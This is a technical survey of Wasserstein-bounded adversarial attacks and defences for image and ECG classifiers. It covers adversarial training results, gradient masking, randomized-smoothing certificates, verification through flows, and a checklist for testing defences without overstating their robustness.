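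The test is narrow, though. Hu and colleagues trained with a step size of 0.06 and tested steps from 0.02 to 0.08. On MNIST at 200, accuracy stayed between 67% and 72%, and steps of 0.08 did no better than steps of 0.06. They kept the projection and ℓ2 direction used in training. This attack had already missed many adversarial examples on the 2019 MNIST network, and it may be missing as many here. The exact attack would be the obvious check, but neither team's papers report attacking the other's retrained networks. Subramanyam's Sinkhorn attack did defeat the retrained MNIST network, but it does not keep its images inside the Wasserstein ball.

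### Why does CIFAR-10 accuracy stop at 43%?

The retrained CIFAR-10 network loses 32 points by radius 100, another nine by 200, and no more at larger radii. Hu and colleagues do not explain the plateau, so what follows is inference from their tables and code.

The script records the radius at which the network first misclassifies an image and counts that image as failed from then on, so the accuracy curve can never rise. Its flat stretch between budgets of 200 and 1,600 means that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 test images failed for the first time in that range.

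Part of the flat stretch may not reflect actual tests. With its default settings, the script stops at about 1,230 on this scale under the more likely conversion, so the last column would repeat the result from that point. Under the other conversion, it stops at about 410, so the last two columns would both be repeats. Both stopping points are above 400, so the flat stretch from 200 to 400 needs another explanation.

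*Real robustness.* At radius 800, under the likelier conversion, the attacker can move about 380 units of a typical photograph's brightness by one pixel, while about seven units can defeat an undefended network almost completely. Robustness curves normally slope, as the MNIST one does, because images differ in how close they are to being misclassified. For this curve to be accurate, about 41% of the photographs would have to be vulnerable by radius 200, and almost none of the remaining 43% vulnerable at two to four times that radius.

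A network could achieve this by relying on features the attack cannot change. The attack moves brightness only within a colour channel, so the total amounts of red, green and blue each stay fixed. If Hu and colleagues kept the 5 × 5 squares from the code they built on, the rough layout of colours also survives at every radius. A network that recognised ships by blue at the bottom of the picture would then be hard to fool with such short moves, but an attacker allowed to use the whole Wasserstein ball could still rearrange the colours.

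Gradient masking may explain the plateau. If the network is so confident about a photograph that the loss rounds to zero, the gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The photograph then stays correctly classified at every radius and step size. This fits the data well, since the plateau lies between 42% and 44% for all four step sizes. A small but nonzero gradient would not have this effect, because ℓ2 steps rescale it.

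The network may have overfitted to the attack by learning to recognise the images that this particular attack produces at large radii. The smallest training radius, 0.1, is about 307 on this scale, so the network loses accuracy at radii smaller than any it trained on and stops losing it at about the smallest training radius. The script's records cannot show accuracy going back up, so they would not reveal this overfitting.

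Accuracy on blurred photographs gives some evidence against real robustness. Hu and colleagues ran the same network on test photographs they had blurred, a change that uses no gradient. A blur with a 5-pixel kernel, at an average Wasserstein distance of 1.6, reduced accuracy to 35.1%, and one with a 7-pixel kernel, at 2.2, reduced it to 24.7%. Both distances are well within the range of radii used in training, but accuracy fell below the plateau, so the plateau cannot extend that far. Under the more likely conversion, these distances lie beyond the end of the table, so the blurs do not contradict the 43% figure.

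Masking and overfitting both seem more plausible than real robustness, and they may well occur together. The network is public, so counting the photographs whose gradient is exactly zero would take minutes. Until someone does this or runs the exact attack, 43% is only an upper bound, and probably a loose one.

### The cost on unaltered images

All of these networks give up some ordinary accuracy:

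| Training | MNIST, without attack | CIFAR-10, without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 94.8% |
| 2019 attack | 97.3% | 81.7% |
| Frank-Wolfe, by Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 82.6% |
| Larger ℓ2 steps, by Hu and colleagues | 92.8% | 84.4% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by 10 to 13 percentage points, whichever attack the training uses. On MNIST, the loss grows with the strength of the training. The most strongly trained network misclassifies 7.2% of clean digits, more than six times as many as the undefended network. Its training included radii large enough for an attacker to redraw a digit, which may explain part of the increase.

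### Shifts, rotations and blurs

A main argument for the Wasserstein distance was that it treats natural changes such as shifts and rotations as small. One might hope that training against Wasserstein attacks would make a network better at handling them. Hu and colleagues tested this with their retrained networks:

| Change | Size | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, retrained | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, retrained |
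|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 5% of width | 97.8% | 91.2% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| | 10% | 85.8% | 82.3% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| | 20% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation | 5° | 98.5% | 91.0% | 91.6% | 82.8% |
| | 10° | 97.7% | 88.7% | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| | 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 3-pixel kernel | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| | 5-pixel kernel | 93.1% | 75.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
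| | 7-pixel kernel | 62.4% | 58.4% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

On MNIST, the retrained network is worse in eight of the nine tests and one point better in the other. On CIFAR-10, it is worse in five. Hu and colleagues count blurs on CIFAR-10 as the only success, but in their table the retrained network is also 6.5 points better on photographs rotated by 20°.

Much of the retrained network's deficit on CIFAR-10 comes from its lower accuracy on clean images. It starts 10.4 points behind the undefended network and is 10.5 points behind after a 5% shift, so the shift barely changes the gap. Rotating the images by 10° lowers its accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 8.2 for the undefended network. It therefore tolerates rotation better, but the undefended network is still the better choice unless the images are blurred or rotated by a large angle.

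The gain on blurs may come from the smoothed projection. Smoothing spreads each pixel's brightness over its neighbours, so the network trains on many slightly blurred photographs. This explanation is incomplete, because the MNIST network trained with the same kind of projection and became worse at blurs. It loses 4.8 points under a 3-pixel blur, compared with 0.3 for the undefended network.

Hu and colleagues mention that a trainer who knows the images will arrive shifted or rotated can shift and rotate the training images, which is simpler than defending a larger radius.

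## Certified robustness through Wasserstein smoothing

A certified radius does not depend on any particular attack, unlike the accuracies reported for adversarially trained networks. In 2019, Wong and colleagues concluded that existing ways of proving ℓ∞ robustness would not work for Wasserstein limits.

Those methods start with the lowest and highest values each pixel can take. From these they calculate a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer, up to the class scores. If the true class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no allowed image can change the prediction.

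For a Wasserstein ball, the pixel ranges become too wide to be useful even at a small radius. An average MNIST digit has a total brightness of 102, so moving all the brightness of one white pixel to a black neighbour takes a radius of about 0.01. At radius 0.1, the attacker can move that brightness ten pixels, and so can fill any black pixel within ten pixels of a white one. Nearly every pixel can therefore take any value from 0 to 1. The attacker can't make all these changes at once, but separate ranges don't capture that limit. They allow an all-black image and every other digit, so the proof always fails.

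At much smaller radii the ranges are still somewhat informative, since an ℓ∞ proof with a limit of 0.1 covers a Wasserstein radius of about 0.001 on an average digit. Wong and colleagues also found that another part of the method, a linear optimisation over the allowed images, adapts easily to the Wasserstein ball, but they expected that overcoming the problem with the ranges would take fundamentally new techniques.

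### Adding noise to flows

Later the same year, Levine and Feizi published a certificate that builds on randomized smoothing instead of ranges. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) developed this method for ℓ2 limits. A smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of an image, runs an ordinary network on each and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the image only slightly changes which noisy copies are likely, so it can only slightly change the vote. With Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.5.

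Independent noise on every pixel suits ℓp limits. For a Wasserstein limit, Levine and Feizi add the noise to the movement of brightness between neighbouring pixels. This is easiest to see on a single row of pixels. Let δ_i be the amount of brightness that crosses from pixel i to pixel i + 1, with a negative value for movement to the left. The new image is

$$x'_i=x_i+\delta_{i-1}-\delta_i,$$

with no flow past either end of the row. Whatever the first i pixels lose must cross the boundary after pixel i, so only one set of flows turns x into x′:

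$$\delta_i=\sum_{j\le i}x_j-\sum_{j\le i}x'_j.$$

Each unit of brightness that crosses a boundary travels one pixel. The least transport cost is therefore the sum of the absolute flows, which is their ℓ1 norm:

$$W(x,x')=\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$

For the earlier change from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0.5), the flow is 0.5 across each of the two boundaries. The flows add up to 1.0, the distance found before. Both transport plans in that example, shifting everything by one place or moving half the brightness by two places, give the same flows.

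A Wasserstein limit on the image is thus an ℓ1 limit on the flows, and Levine and Feizi could use an existing ℓ1 guarantee from Lecuyer and colleagues. It requires Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. If Δ(x, δ) is the image that results from applying flows δ to x, the smoothed score of class i is

$$\bar f_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[f_i(\Delta(x,\delta))\big],$$

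where every flow receives independent Laplace noise with standard deviation σ. Their theorem states that if

$$\bar f_i(x)\;\ge\; e^{2\sqrt2\,\rho/\sigma}\,\max_{k\neq i}\bar f_k(x),$$

then class i still has the highest score for every image within Wasserstein distance ρ of x.

The exponent comes from the Laplace density, which changes at any point by a factor of at most e^{√2ρ/σ} when the noise is shifted by a total of ρ. The top class's score can shrink by at most this factor and any other class's score can grow by at most this factor, so the prediction cannot change if the top score is more than e^{2√2ρ/σ} times every other score.

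### What changes in two dimensions

An image has flows between horizontally and vertically adjacent pixels, 1,512 in all for an MNIST digit. Many sets of flows now produce the same change, because brightness can circulate round a block of four pixels without changing the image. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest ℓ1 norm among these sets.

The proof still holds because the noise is additive. Adding random flows to an image gives the same distribution of noisy copies whichever set of flows is assumed to have produced the image, so the proof can use the smallest set without finding it.

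Flows between adjacent pixels also correspond to city-block distance, which gives a diagonal step a length of 2 instead of the straight-line √2 that the attacks use. City-block distance is at most √2 times straight-line distance, so certifying a straight-line radius r means certifying a city-block radius of √2r, and the exponent becomes 4r/σ.

In practice, Levine and Feizi count votes and treat all rival classes as one. If p is the share of votes for the winner, the certified radius is

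$$r=\frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.0025 × ln 99, or about 0.011. For an average digit, the proof covers moving the brightness of slightly more than one white pixel by one pixel.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so Levine and Feizi used 1,000 noisy copies to pick the winning class and another 10,000 to find a value that p exceeds with 95% confidence. Each certificate therefore carries up to a 5% risk that this value is too high. The sampling also caps the radius at about 2.03σ, which is what the formula gives for p = 0.9997, the highest value the sample can support even if all 10,000 copies agree.

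### Certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table gives the accuracy of the smoothed classifier on unaltered images, the accuracy of the underlying network on single noisy copies, and the median certified radius. The smoothed classifier correctly classifies at least half of all test images with a certified radius of that size or larger.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Smoothed accuracy | Accuracy on single noisy copies | Median certified radius |
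|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.7% | 97.9% | 0.0101 |
| | 0.01 | 98.0% | 95.0% | 0.0132 |
| | 0.02 | 94.0% | 79.7% | 0.0095 |
| | 0.05 | 74.2% | 43.7% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 87.0% | 86.0% | 0.000101 |
| | 0.0001 | 83.4% | 82.1% | 0.000179 |
| | 0.0002 | 77.6% | 75.5% | 0.000223 |
| | 0.0005 | 68.8% | 65.1% | 0.000209 |
| | 0.001 | 61.7% | 57.0% | 0.000127 |

More noise increases the certified radius for a given vote share, but it also splits the vote, so the radius rises and then falls as noise is added. In the first row for each dataset, the median radius equals the cap of 2.03σ. This means that all 10,000 votes for the typical image went to the same class, and more samples alone would have given a larger certificate.

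The noise is heavy even when σ is small, because σ is a fraction of the image's total brightness. For an average digit, σ = 0.01 is about the brightness of one white pixel per flow. Four flows meet at each interior pixel, so the noise there has a standard deviation of about 2, where white is 1. The network can still classify these images because Levine and Feizi trained it on images with the same noise.

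Adding Laplace noise directly to the pixels also gives a certificate, since the ℓ1 change to an image is at most twice the Wasserstein distance. On MNIST, its best median certified radius was 0.0062, less than half of the 0.0132 achieved by adding noise to the flows. The difference between the certificate formulas explains only a factor of √2. Levine and Feizi attribute the rest to how the noise affects patches of the image. In a k × k patch, independent pixel noise gives the total brightness a variance of k²σ². Flow noise inside the patch cancels, so only the flows across its border contribute, giving a variance of 4kσ². For a patch ten pixels wide, that is 40σ² instead of 100σ². Flow noise adds more variance than pixel noise to patches narrower than four pixels, so its advantage depends on the network using larger regions, which the network's higher accuracy suggests it does.

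These certified radii are much smaller than the radii at which attacks succeed. The MNIST median of 0.0132 is about a tenth of the average radius at which Hu and colleagues' attack fools an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the exact attack cuts an undefended network's accuracy to 30% at radius 0.001, which is more than four times the best certified median of 0.000223. That median radius allows an attacker to move about a third of a unit of brightness by one pixel in a typical photograph. The classifier also loses 17 points of ordinary accuracy in exchange for this guarantee.

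More noise would not extend the proof to a radius of 0.1 on MNIST. With 10,000 votes and this formula, that radius would require a σ of about 0.05, where the median certificate is zero.

### A better radius from the same votes

The formula wastes some of the evidence. It lets the winner's share shrink and the rivals' share grow by the largest possible factor at the same time, but the shares must add up to 1. It is enough to check that the rivals' combined share, 1 − p, cannot grow past one half:

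$$(1-p)\,e^{\sqrt2\,\rho/\sigma}<\tfrac12\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho<\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) gives this bound for Laplace noise and ℓ1 changes, credits it to Teng and colleagues, and describes it as tight. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the same radius by a different method. The bound also applies to flow smoothing, which needs only an ℓ1 guarantee for Laplace noise. For straight-line distances it becomes (σ/2) ln(1/(2(1 − p))), which raises the radius in the worked example from 0.011 to 0.020.

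The vote share p can be calculated from each published median radius, so the better formula can be applied without a new experiment. At σ = 0.01 on MNIST, the median of 0.0132 implies p = 0.995, for which the better formula gives 0.023. The best CIFAR-10 median rises from 0.00022 to 0.00038. Both certified radii increase about 1.7-fold but remain far below the usual attack radii.

Other kinds of noise might help further. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) replaces random, additive noise with a method that computes the smoothed scores exactly, so sampling error no longer limits the radius. It obtained larger ℓ1 certificates than earlier methods. The method does not automatically carry over to image flows, because without additive noise the result can depend on which of the many possible flows represents the image, and the defender may pick a different flow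 from the one in the proof. On a single row there is only one possible flow, so this problem does not arise.

### Accuracy under the 2019 attack

Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed networks with the 2019 attack. On MNIST, the smoothed network did better than the undefended, binarised and ℓ∞-robust networks. At small radii, it also did better than the network Wong and colleagues trained on Wasserstein attacks, but at large radii it did worse. On 1,000 random CIFAR-10 photographs, the smoothed network clearly beat the undefended network but not the adversarially trained one.

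This ranking deserves little weight. The adversarially trained MNIST network that ranked ahead at large radii has about 1% accuracy at radius 0.1 under the exact attack. The smoothed network's curve may also be inflated, since it comes from the same weak attack, run with estimated gradients. Levine and Feizi describe their measured accuracies as a lower bound, because repeated random votes can count a correct image as misclassified. But that bound applies only to accuracy under this one attack, and robust accuracy could still be much lower.

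The median radius that the smoothed MNIST network withstood in this test was about a hundred times its certified radius. Levine and Feizi saw the gap as a reason to seek both better certificates and better attacks. The tighter formula narrows it by a factor of 1.7. Hu and colleagues reduced the radius needed to attack an undefended MNIST network by a factor of 3.3. If their attack did the same here, the remaining gap would be a factor of about 17, but this is a guess because their tables do not include the smoothed network. Apart from the sampling risk, the half of the digits certified at 0.0132 are safe from any attack within that radius.

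### A proof without random noise

Flows also provide a way round the obstacle that Wong and colleagues described. Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, start from a fixed reference image R and write every other image as R + Aδ, where A is the matrix that applies flows. If the network's first layer computes W₁x + b₁, the same layer expressed in flows is

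$$W_1(R+A\delta)+b_1=(W_1A)\,\delta+(W_1R+b_1).$$

The result is an ordinary network that takes flows as its input. Any tool that can prove robustness to ℓ1 changes to that input also proves the original network's Wasserstein robustness.

This works where pixel ranges fail because an ℓ1 limit sets one budget for the whole image. If a first-layer unit covers 16 pixels with weights of +0.1 and −0.1 in a chequered pattern, and each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, the unit's weighted sum can vary over a range of 1.6. An attacker who can move one unit of brightness by one pixel changes that sum by at most 0.2, the difference between two neighbouring weights. The flow version of the layer contains these differences.

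Wegel and colleagues tested the idea on 100 MNIST digits with a network of three fully connected layers and an ℓ1 verifier called FROWN. They tried six reference images, including random noise and actual digits. The average certificate hardly depended on the reference, but the best reference varied from digit to digit, so keeping the largest certificate for each digit helped substantially. Excluding flows that would make a pixel negative can also help, and it increased the radius by a factor of 1.6 in one example with a linear classifier. Combined with a verifier that always finds a proof when one exists, this exclusion would give the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, but they did not test such a verifier.

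Their certificates were about four times as large as those of a smoothed network with similar accuracy (around 98%). Some of that advantage may come from the comparison itself, because their radii use city-block distance and they do not say whether they converted Levine and Feizi's straight-line radii. If they did not, the factor is closer to 2.8. The better smoothing formula would reduce it further. They do not claim that their method is better in general, because FROWN's bounds loosen quickly as networks get deeper, while smoothing works with a network of any depth.

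(They also propose an attack that takes gradient steps on flows. It ran about 160 times faster than the 2019 attack, but in first experiments it needed perturbations about 1.2 times as large.)

### Heart recordings

A time series with one variable is a single row of values, so flows are unique and the Wasserstein distance has a simple formula. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023) uses this to attack classifiers of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. One dataset has two classes, normal heartbeats and heart attacks, and another has five classes of heart failure.

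The attack takes a gradient step, clips the change at each time point to an ℓ∞ limit, and then reduces the Wasserstein distance by gradient descent until the signal is inside the Wasserstein ball. The highest success rates were 100% on the five-class dataset, 62% on the heartbeat dataset and 74% on a third dataset, which has only 23 training examples. On some datasets the success rate fell as the Wasserstein limit grew, so at higher limits the search missed adversarial examples that it had found at lower ones.

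Wang and colleagues also report that their attack usually succeeded more often than ℓ∞ PGD at the same scale. They set the ℓ∞ limit to the largest change in any of their Wasserstein examples, so all those examples were available to the ℓ∞ attacker too. A thorough ℓ∞ attack would have done at least as well, so the result reflects a weak baseline. The distance is also a problem, because electrocardiograms have negative values and the description of the attack includes no step that converts them into non-negative mass with a fixed total. Without that step, the formula does not compute a transport cost.

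Wang and colleagues tried Levine and Feizi's smoothing as a defence. With σ = 0.01, certified accuracy was as high as 100% for radii below 0.01, fell as the radius grew, and levelled off beyond 0.1. The flat part cannot be a real guarantee, because certifying a radius of 0.1 at this noise level requires the rival classes to have a combined share below about one in two trillion, and the estimate came from only 100 noisy copies. Most likely, the average score for some signals rounded to exactly 1, which satisfies the condition at every radius. Even if all 100 copies were classified the same way, a 95% confidence bound would allow a radius of only 0.012.

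Wang and colleagues also ran smoothing, with σ = 0.1, on adversarial signals that had already fooled the unsmoothed networks. It corrected some signals whose perturbations were small. It helped little beyond a distance of about 0.06, and very little at any distance when the ℓ∞ limit was 0.2. This is fairly strong evidence against that version of the defence, since the attacks did not target the smoothed classifier. It does not contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee for signals whose vote was close. Wang and colleagues do not mention retraining their networks on noisy signals, as Levine and Feizi did for images, and a network not trained on such noise would probably produce close votes.

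## How to test a defence without overstating its robustness

Most published defences against adversarial examples have failed when other people tested them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Seven depended on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. Almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got round all thirteen of the newer defences they tested, without needing new techniques. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

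A Wasserstein test can go wrong in all the same ways and in a few more, because even checking whether an image is within the allowed distance requires solving an optimisation problem. The steps below adapt the general rules to this case. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and the same is true of this one.

### Close the threat model

A threat model is closed if every change to the image counts against a limit. The 2019 definition was open because dimming an image didn't count. A closed version has to specify the distance between pixels (straight-line or city-block), the treatment of colour channels, the total brightness, the pixel range, the unit of the radius and the attacker's knowledge. A testable claim would be something like this: "For at least 80% of the MNIST test digits, an attacker who has this network's weights cannot change its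 prediction with any image that has the same total brightness as the original, pixels between 0 and 1, and a straight-line Wasserstein distance of at most 0.3 from the original."

A tester can check the distance definition for gaps by dimming some images, or brightening their red channel and darkening the blue one, and computing how far each altered image is from its original. If a visible change has a distance of zero, the definition needs to be fixed before anyone runs an attack.

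Limits on the attacker's computing time don't belong in the threat model. A defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Letting brightness move only within a small square around each pixel is also a shortcut for the attacker, so the tester should widen the square to see whether accuracy falls. Widening it cut the ℓ∞-robust MNIST network's accuracy from 41% to zero.

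### Measure the finished images

Attack code usually reports the cost of its own transport plan or the radius it was given. Either value may differ from the Wasserstein distance between the original image and the one the classifier receives, because clipping or repair may have changed the image afterwards. The tester should therefore recompute the distance for every finished image with a linear-programming solver, as Wu and colleagues did for 100 digits.

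A full MNIST plan has 615,000 unknowns, but it isn't necessary to solve for all of them. With straight-line distances, brightness that both images share at a pixel can stay there, because sending it away and replacing it from elsewhere would be a detour, which is never shorter than the direct route. The solver therefore only needs the pixels that became darker as sources and the pixels that became brighter as destinations. If an attack darkened 30 pixels and brightened 30 others, the programme has 900 unknowns. Any plan within the budget is enough to accept an image, so only a rejection requires the optimal plan.

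At small radii, rounding alone can exceed the attack's whole budget. Suppose an attack has slightly altered every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph and the tester saves the result with the usual 256 brightness levels. Rounding shifts each of the 3,072 values by about 0.001 on average, or about 3 units in all. About half of that amount has to move at least one pixel, so rounding can add 1.5 units of transport, while the budget at radius 0.001 is about 1.45 units for a typical photograph. The tester should therefore measure the images in the form the network will see.

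The same calculation shows how much of the budget the attack used. In the check by Wu and colleagues, average use was 22% for the 2019 attack, 80% for Frank-Wolfe and 89% for exact PGD, the last two both after repair. Budget use is most informative for images on which the attack failed, because an attack that stops at its first success can leave budget unused on the others. If the attack moved the images it failed on by only a fifth of the allowed distance, it hardly tested the defence on them.

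High usage is not enough, though. A plain blur can use the entire budget without taking any account of the classifier.

### Change the settings until accuracy stops falling

A bad choice for any of an attack's settings can make a defence look robust. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that their exact attack reached its highest loss with steps of 0.01. Steps of 0.001 were very slow, and steps of 0.1 made the loss fluctuate. The 2019 attack needed steps at least ten times larger, so the best step size depends on the projection as well as the dataset. It is worth trying sizes a factor of ten apart for each attack. The tester should also compare sign steps with steps that follow the size of the gradient, since that choice made such a difference in 2020.

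Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps until doubling it no longer makes more images fail. Under ordinary ℓ∞ limits, attacks on photographs generally settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, but some cases have needed a million. If a test raises the radius every few steps, as the 2019 one did, the tester should repeat the attack at a few fixed radii with far more steps.

Restarting an attack from different points helps keep it from getting stuck. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten random starting points, and report that starting away from the original image can cut the size of the change an attack needs by 10%. Pixel noise is a poor starting point for a Wasserstein attack because it changes the image's total brightness. It is easier to shift random amounts of brightness between random pairs of nearby pixels until half the budget is used.

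The loss also needs checking. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. An attack can maximise an inconsistent loss exactly and still not fool the network. The choice of loss made a large difference to the shared-budget attacks on CIFAR-10. If a very confident network makes the usual gradient vanish, attacking the raw class scores can restore it. This would be a sensible first attempt on the retrained CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy stops falling at 43%. Running the attack once for each of the nine wrong labels also sometimes works better than pushing away from the right one.

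Failure at this stage shows up as a curve that is still falling when the test ends, or as accuracy that shifts by several points when someone changes a setting.

### Attack the whole defence, with and without gradients

If the defence processes the image before classifying it, the attack has to include that processing. When a step has no useful gradient, as with a threshold, backward-pass approximation keeps the step in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth substitute in the backward pass. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that using the substitute in both passes was much less effective, and did not work at all against one defence.

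The method is strong enough to be a minimum requirement for testing a defence. Guo and colleagues proposed five image transformations as defences for ImageNet classifiers, including rounding pixel values, JPEG compression and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. The best of them kept over 60% accuracy in the original tests. An attack that treated the transformations as the identity function when computing the gradient, and averaged over any randomness, reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0%.

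Attacks that use no gradients are mainly useful for detecting when a gradient-based attack has failed. An attacker who can see the gradient has strictly more information, so attacks without it should almost always do worse, on individual images as well as on average. If only the gradient-free attack can change an image's classification, that is evidence of gradient masking. Random sampling is the simplest such attack, and finding adversarial examples among 100,000 random points when PGD found none is a clear sign that PGD has failed. Finding none by random sampling is little evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails once in a billion random trials has only about a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in a million.

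The main Wasserstein attacks from 2019 and 2020 all follow gradients, but a gradient-free one would be easy to build on transport plans:

1. Start from the plan that moves nothing.
2. Pick two nearby pixels at random and propose moving some brightness from one to the other.
3. Reject the move if the plan's cost would exceed the budget or a pixel would leave the range from 0 to 1.
4. Otherwise run the full defence on the new image, and keep the move if the score of the true class drops relative to its closest rival.
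5. Repeat, sometimes undoing an earlier move to free some of the budget.

Every image tried during the search is allowed, so the search needs no projection step that could introduce errors. It would need many thousands of runs of the network per image, which is feasible for a few hundred MNIST digits.

Transferred attacks, in which the tester makes adversarial images for a different network and tries them on the defended one, take even less effort. They can also expose a faulty test, as happened with thermometer encoding, the defence that turns each pixel into a row of binary values. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the gradient attack that its inventors had designed for it. Images made for an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered that to 67%. A transferred attack should be weaker than a gradient attack on the defended network itself, so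 the gradient attack must have been faulty. A better gradient attack lowered accuracy to 30%.

The best source network is as similar as possible to the target, and the images should fool the source with high confidence. For Wasserstein attacks, the networks that Wu and colleagues trained on Frank-Wolfe and those that Hu and colleagues retrained on their own attack are already good candidates, because they solve the same tasks. Once the adversarial images exist, testing each team's images on the other team's networks would take minutes.

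It also helps to try the attack first on a defended network with a known weakness, such as the public MNIST network that Wong and colleagues trained in 2019. An undefended network is too easy a test, because the attack by Hu and colleagues roughly matches the exact attack there but falls far behind it on the MNIST network. If a new attack cannot bring that network's accuracy at radius 0.1 close to 1%, its failure against another defended network is little evidence that the other network is robust.

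### Raise the radius until nothing survives

With a large enough budget, every attack should succeed. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough, because it lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. If the attack still fails on some images at that budget, the attack is flawed.

A Wasserstein attack cannot change an image's total brightness. With an unlimited radius, it can rearrange a 1 into any other image with the same total. In principle, a classifier could therefore beat random guessing at every radius by judging digits only by their total brightness, or colour images by their totals of red, green and blue. Training a small classifier on those totals alone would measure how much accuracy they allow. If a network's accuracy levels off well above that figure as the radius grows, the network is probably obstructing the attack's search for adversarial images rather than being robust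 to them. Networks trained in the normal way use shapes, so their accuracy should still fall to zero.

Accuracy should also never rise with the radius, but it did for the 2019 MNIST network under the repaired Frank-Wolfe attack. Testers need to keep the raw results for each radius, because they can't see such a rise in a record of first failures alone.

### Score each image by its worst result

Suppose two attacks each leave 60% accuracy. If they fool the same images, 60% is the right figure to report. If they fool different ones, the network is right under both attacks on only 20%. The tester should therefore count an image as robust only if it survives everything, including every attack at a smaller radius:

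$$\text{robust accuracy at }\epsilon\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a\in A,\;r\le\epsilon}\mathbf 1\big[f(a(x_i,r))=y_i\big].$$

Here A is the set of attacks, a(x, r) is the image that attack a returns at radius r, and the bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Wu and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 network as having 56.8% accuracy "against all three attacks" at radius 0.005. That matches the figure for PGD alone, so it seems to be the lowest of three averages rather than the share of photographs classified correctly under every attack. The network classified 82.6% of clean photographs correctly. PGD made it misclassify another 25.8% of the test set, Frank-Wolfe 20.0% and the 2019 attack with lighter smoothing 2.5%. If no two attacks had succeeded on the same photograph, the network would have classified only about 34% correctly under all three. The overlap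 is surely large, so the true share is probably much nearer to 56.8%, but it can't be calculated from the published averages.

The curve of accuracy against attack radius should start at radius zero and continue until accuracy reaches zero. The starting point is the clean accuracy, which shows how much accuracy the defence loses when there is no attack. Carlini and colleagues insist that comparisons with older defences use the lowest accuracy anyone has since measured. A new paper should therefore list the 2019 MNIST network at about 1% accuracy for radius 0.1, rather than the figure its creators reported.

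Publishing the trained network, as Wong and colleagues did, matters as much as any of these checks because it lets others attack the network directly.

### What the standard suites leave out

AutoAttack puts several of these rules into one program. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built it from two versions of PGD that use different losses, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful change, and a gradient-free method called Square Attack. They fixed all the settings in advance, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. They found that some of the attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well.

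The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack for its scores. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covers more than 120 defended models and lists the best known accuracy figure for each one next to its AutoAttack score. It includes both figures because a fixed suite of attacks can miss weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues go further and say that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because none of their strategies would have worked on all thirteen defences they tested. AutoAttack still works as a first test, since a network that fails it needs no further testing, but a network that passes still needs a proper adaptive attack.

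AutoAttack contains no Wasserstein-bounded attack, and other standard suites don't seem to contain one either. A high RobustBench ranking is therefore not evidence of robustness to these attacks. Anyone testing a Wasserstein defence can start from the code that the two 2020 teams released, but has to choose the attacks and settings themselves, which is the step that went wrong in 2019.

Testing practice in recent related work is mixed. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues (2026) tested their networks with AutoAttack, while Bai and colleagues (2025) relied on the attack used in training to measure gains against a shared budget.

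### The barycentre defence

Subramanyam and Raj, in *Barycentric Defense*, propose a defence that requires no training and replaces each image by an average before classification. The method makes five altered copies of the image, four rotated by 2° or 3° in either direction and one shifted by three pixels. It then looks for the image p with the lowest average transport cost to the original and the copies, called a barycentre:

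$$\min_p\ \frac16\sum_{k=1}^{6}W(p,q_k)+\frac{\theta}{2}\,\|x-p\|_2^2.$$

The q_k are the input x and the copies. W includes a small smoothing term, and the last part keeps the result close to the input. A second version leaves out the 3° rotations.

The tests used six existing attacks. These are the accuracies of the network on the attacked images, before and after averaging:

| Attack | MNIST, before → after | CIFAR-10, before → after |
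|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (ℓ∞) | 42.5 → 94.7% | 1.8 → 78.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner (ℓ2) | 63.2 → 96.1% | 0.1 → 83.1% |
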